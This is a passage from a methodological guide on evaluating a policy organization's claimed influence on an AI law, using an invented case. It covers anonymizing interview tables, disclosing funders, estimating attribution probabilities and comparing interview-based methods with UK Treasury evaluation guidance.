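The table shows that the three people who credit Larkfield work in one unit, which reporting "three out of four officials" would hide. It also shows that the adviser, who knew about the bargaining, is missing. The evaluator can add whether each official guessed who the client was and whether she changed an answer after being told.

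Such a table may identify people even without names, for example when "A, drafter" refers to a unit's only drafter. The published version may have to describe A, B and C all as "official in the responsible ministry", but it should keep the letters so that readers can tell whether three quotations come from three people. The evaluator can show the full version to an independent reviewer who has promised to keep it confidential, if the officials agreed to this beforehand. The funder and Larkfield shouldn't see the full version.

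The report should state who paid for the evaluation, who chose the evaluator, and whether she or her employer hopes for more work from either party. If Larkfield read a draft, the report should list the changes Larkfield asked for and those the evaluator made. It should print the counterfactual question in the language she used, because an official asked in French whether an organization informed a policy (*éclairer*) hasn't said whether it influenced the policy (*influencer*).

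When officials disagree, the evaluator should give both accounts in the main text and say which documents favor each. Averaging answers of 5, 5, 5 and 15 days gives 7.5, which nobody in the ministry proposed. D's opinion may deserve more space than C's, since D works in another department and C may only be repeating what A told him.

### A finding in three sentences

For the invented clause, the calculation starts at 20%. The drafter's specific account multiplies the odds by 10, and the matching draft by 3. D's denial multiplies them by two-thirds, and B and C add almost nothing. The result is 83%. If the starting chance varies between 10% and 40% and the ratio for the drafter's account between 4 and 20, the range is 47% to 96%. The finding could read:

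Larkfield's paper probably lengthened the testing period. There is roughly an 80% chance that testers would have had fewer than fifteen days without it, though the chance could be as low as 45% or as high as 95% under other reasonable assumptions. Four of the six officials who worked on the number of days gave interviews. Three credited the paper, but they all belong to one unit, whose dated drafts fit their account. The fourth credited a trade association. This study found no sign that the paper affected the requirement for outside testing, since the first draft already contained it. Larkfield's funder paid for this study.

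"Officials confirmed that Larkfield shaped the law" leaves out the fourth official and the funder, and it extends a finding about ten days to the whole law, though it would be shorter and Larkfield would probably prefer it.

### How the method compares with official standards

*Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a supplement to the British Treasury's Magenta Book on evaluation that was last updated in May 2026, also ranks evaluation methods. It puts random allocation at the top, together with designs that compare the people a policy affected with a well-matched group. The designs it ranks as weaker include comparisons of an actual outcome with a predicted one and studies with no comparison group.

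A counterfactual interview resembles the guidance's comparison with a prediction, except that the official makes the prediction after the event. Asking officials before the decision comes closer to what the guidance describes. Most interviews about a finished law are studies with no comparison group. The guidance says that such a design "should not be reported as an impact evaluation" unless there are strong reasons to rule out other influences, and that a lack of obvious alternatives isn't enough. Few clauses in an AI law would meet that condition, because two governments, a trade association and the release of ChatGPT may also have influenced them.

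The supplement covers only studies that measure effects in numbers, so this isn't a verdict on interviews in general. It also says that impact evaluation is harder when a policy starts everywhere at once and nobody has collected data beforehand, as with most laws. The Magenta Book itself includes process tracing among the methods for cases without a comparison group. But the supplement says that practical obstacles don't change what a weak design can show. An evaluator of Larkfield should therefore call her work a study of attributed influence, or an assessment of a contribution claim, and keep the word "impact" off the cover.
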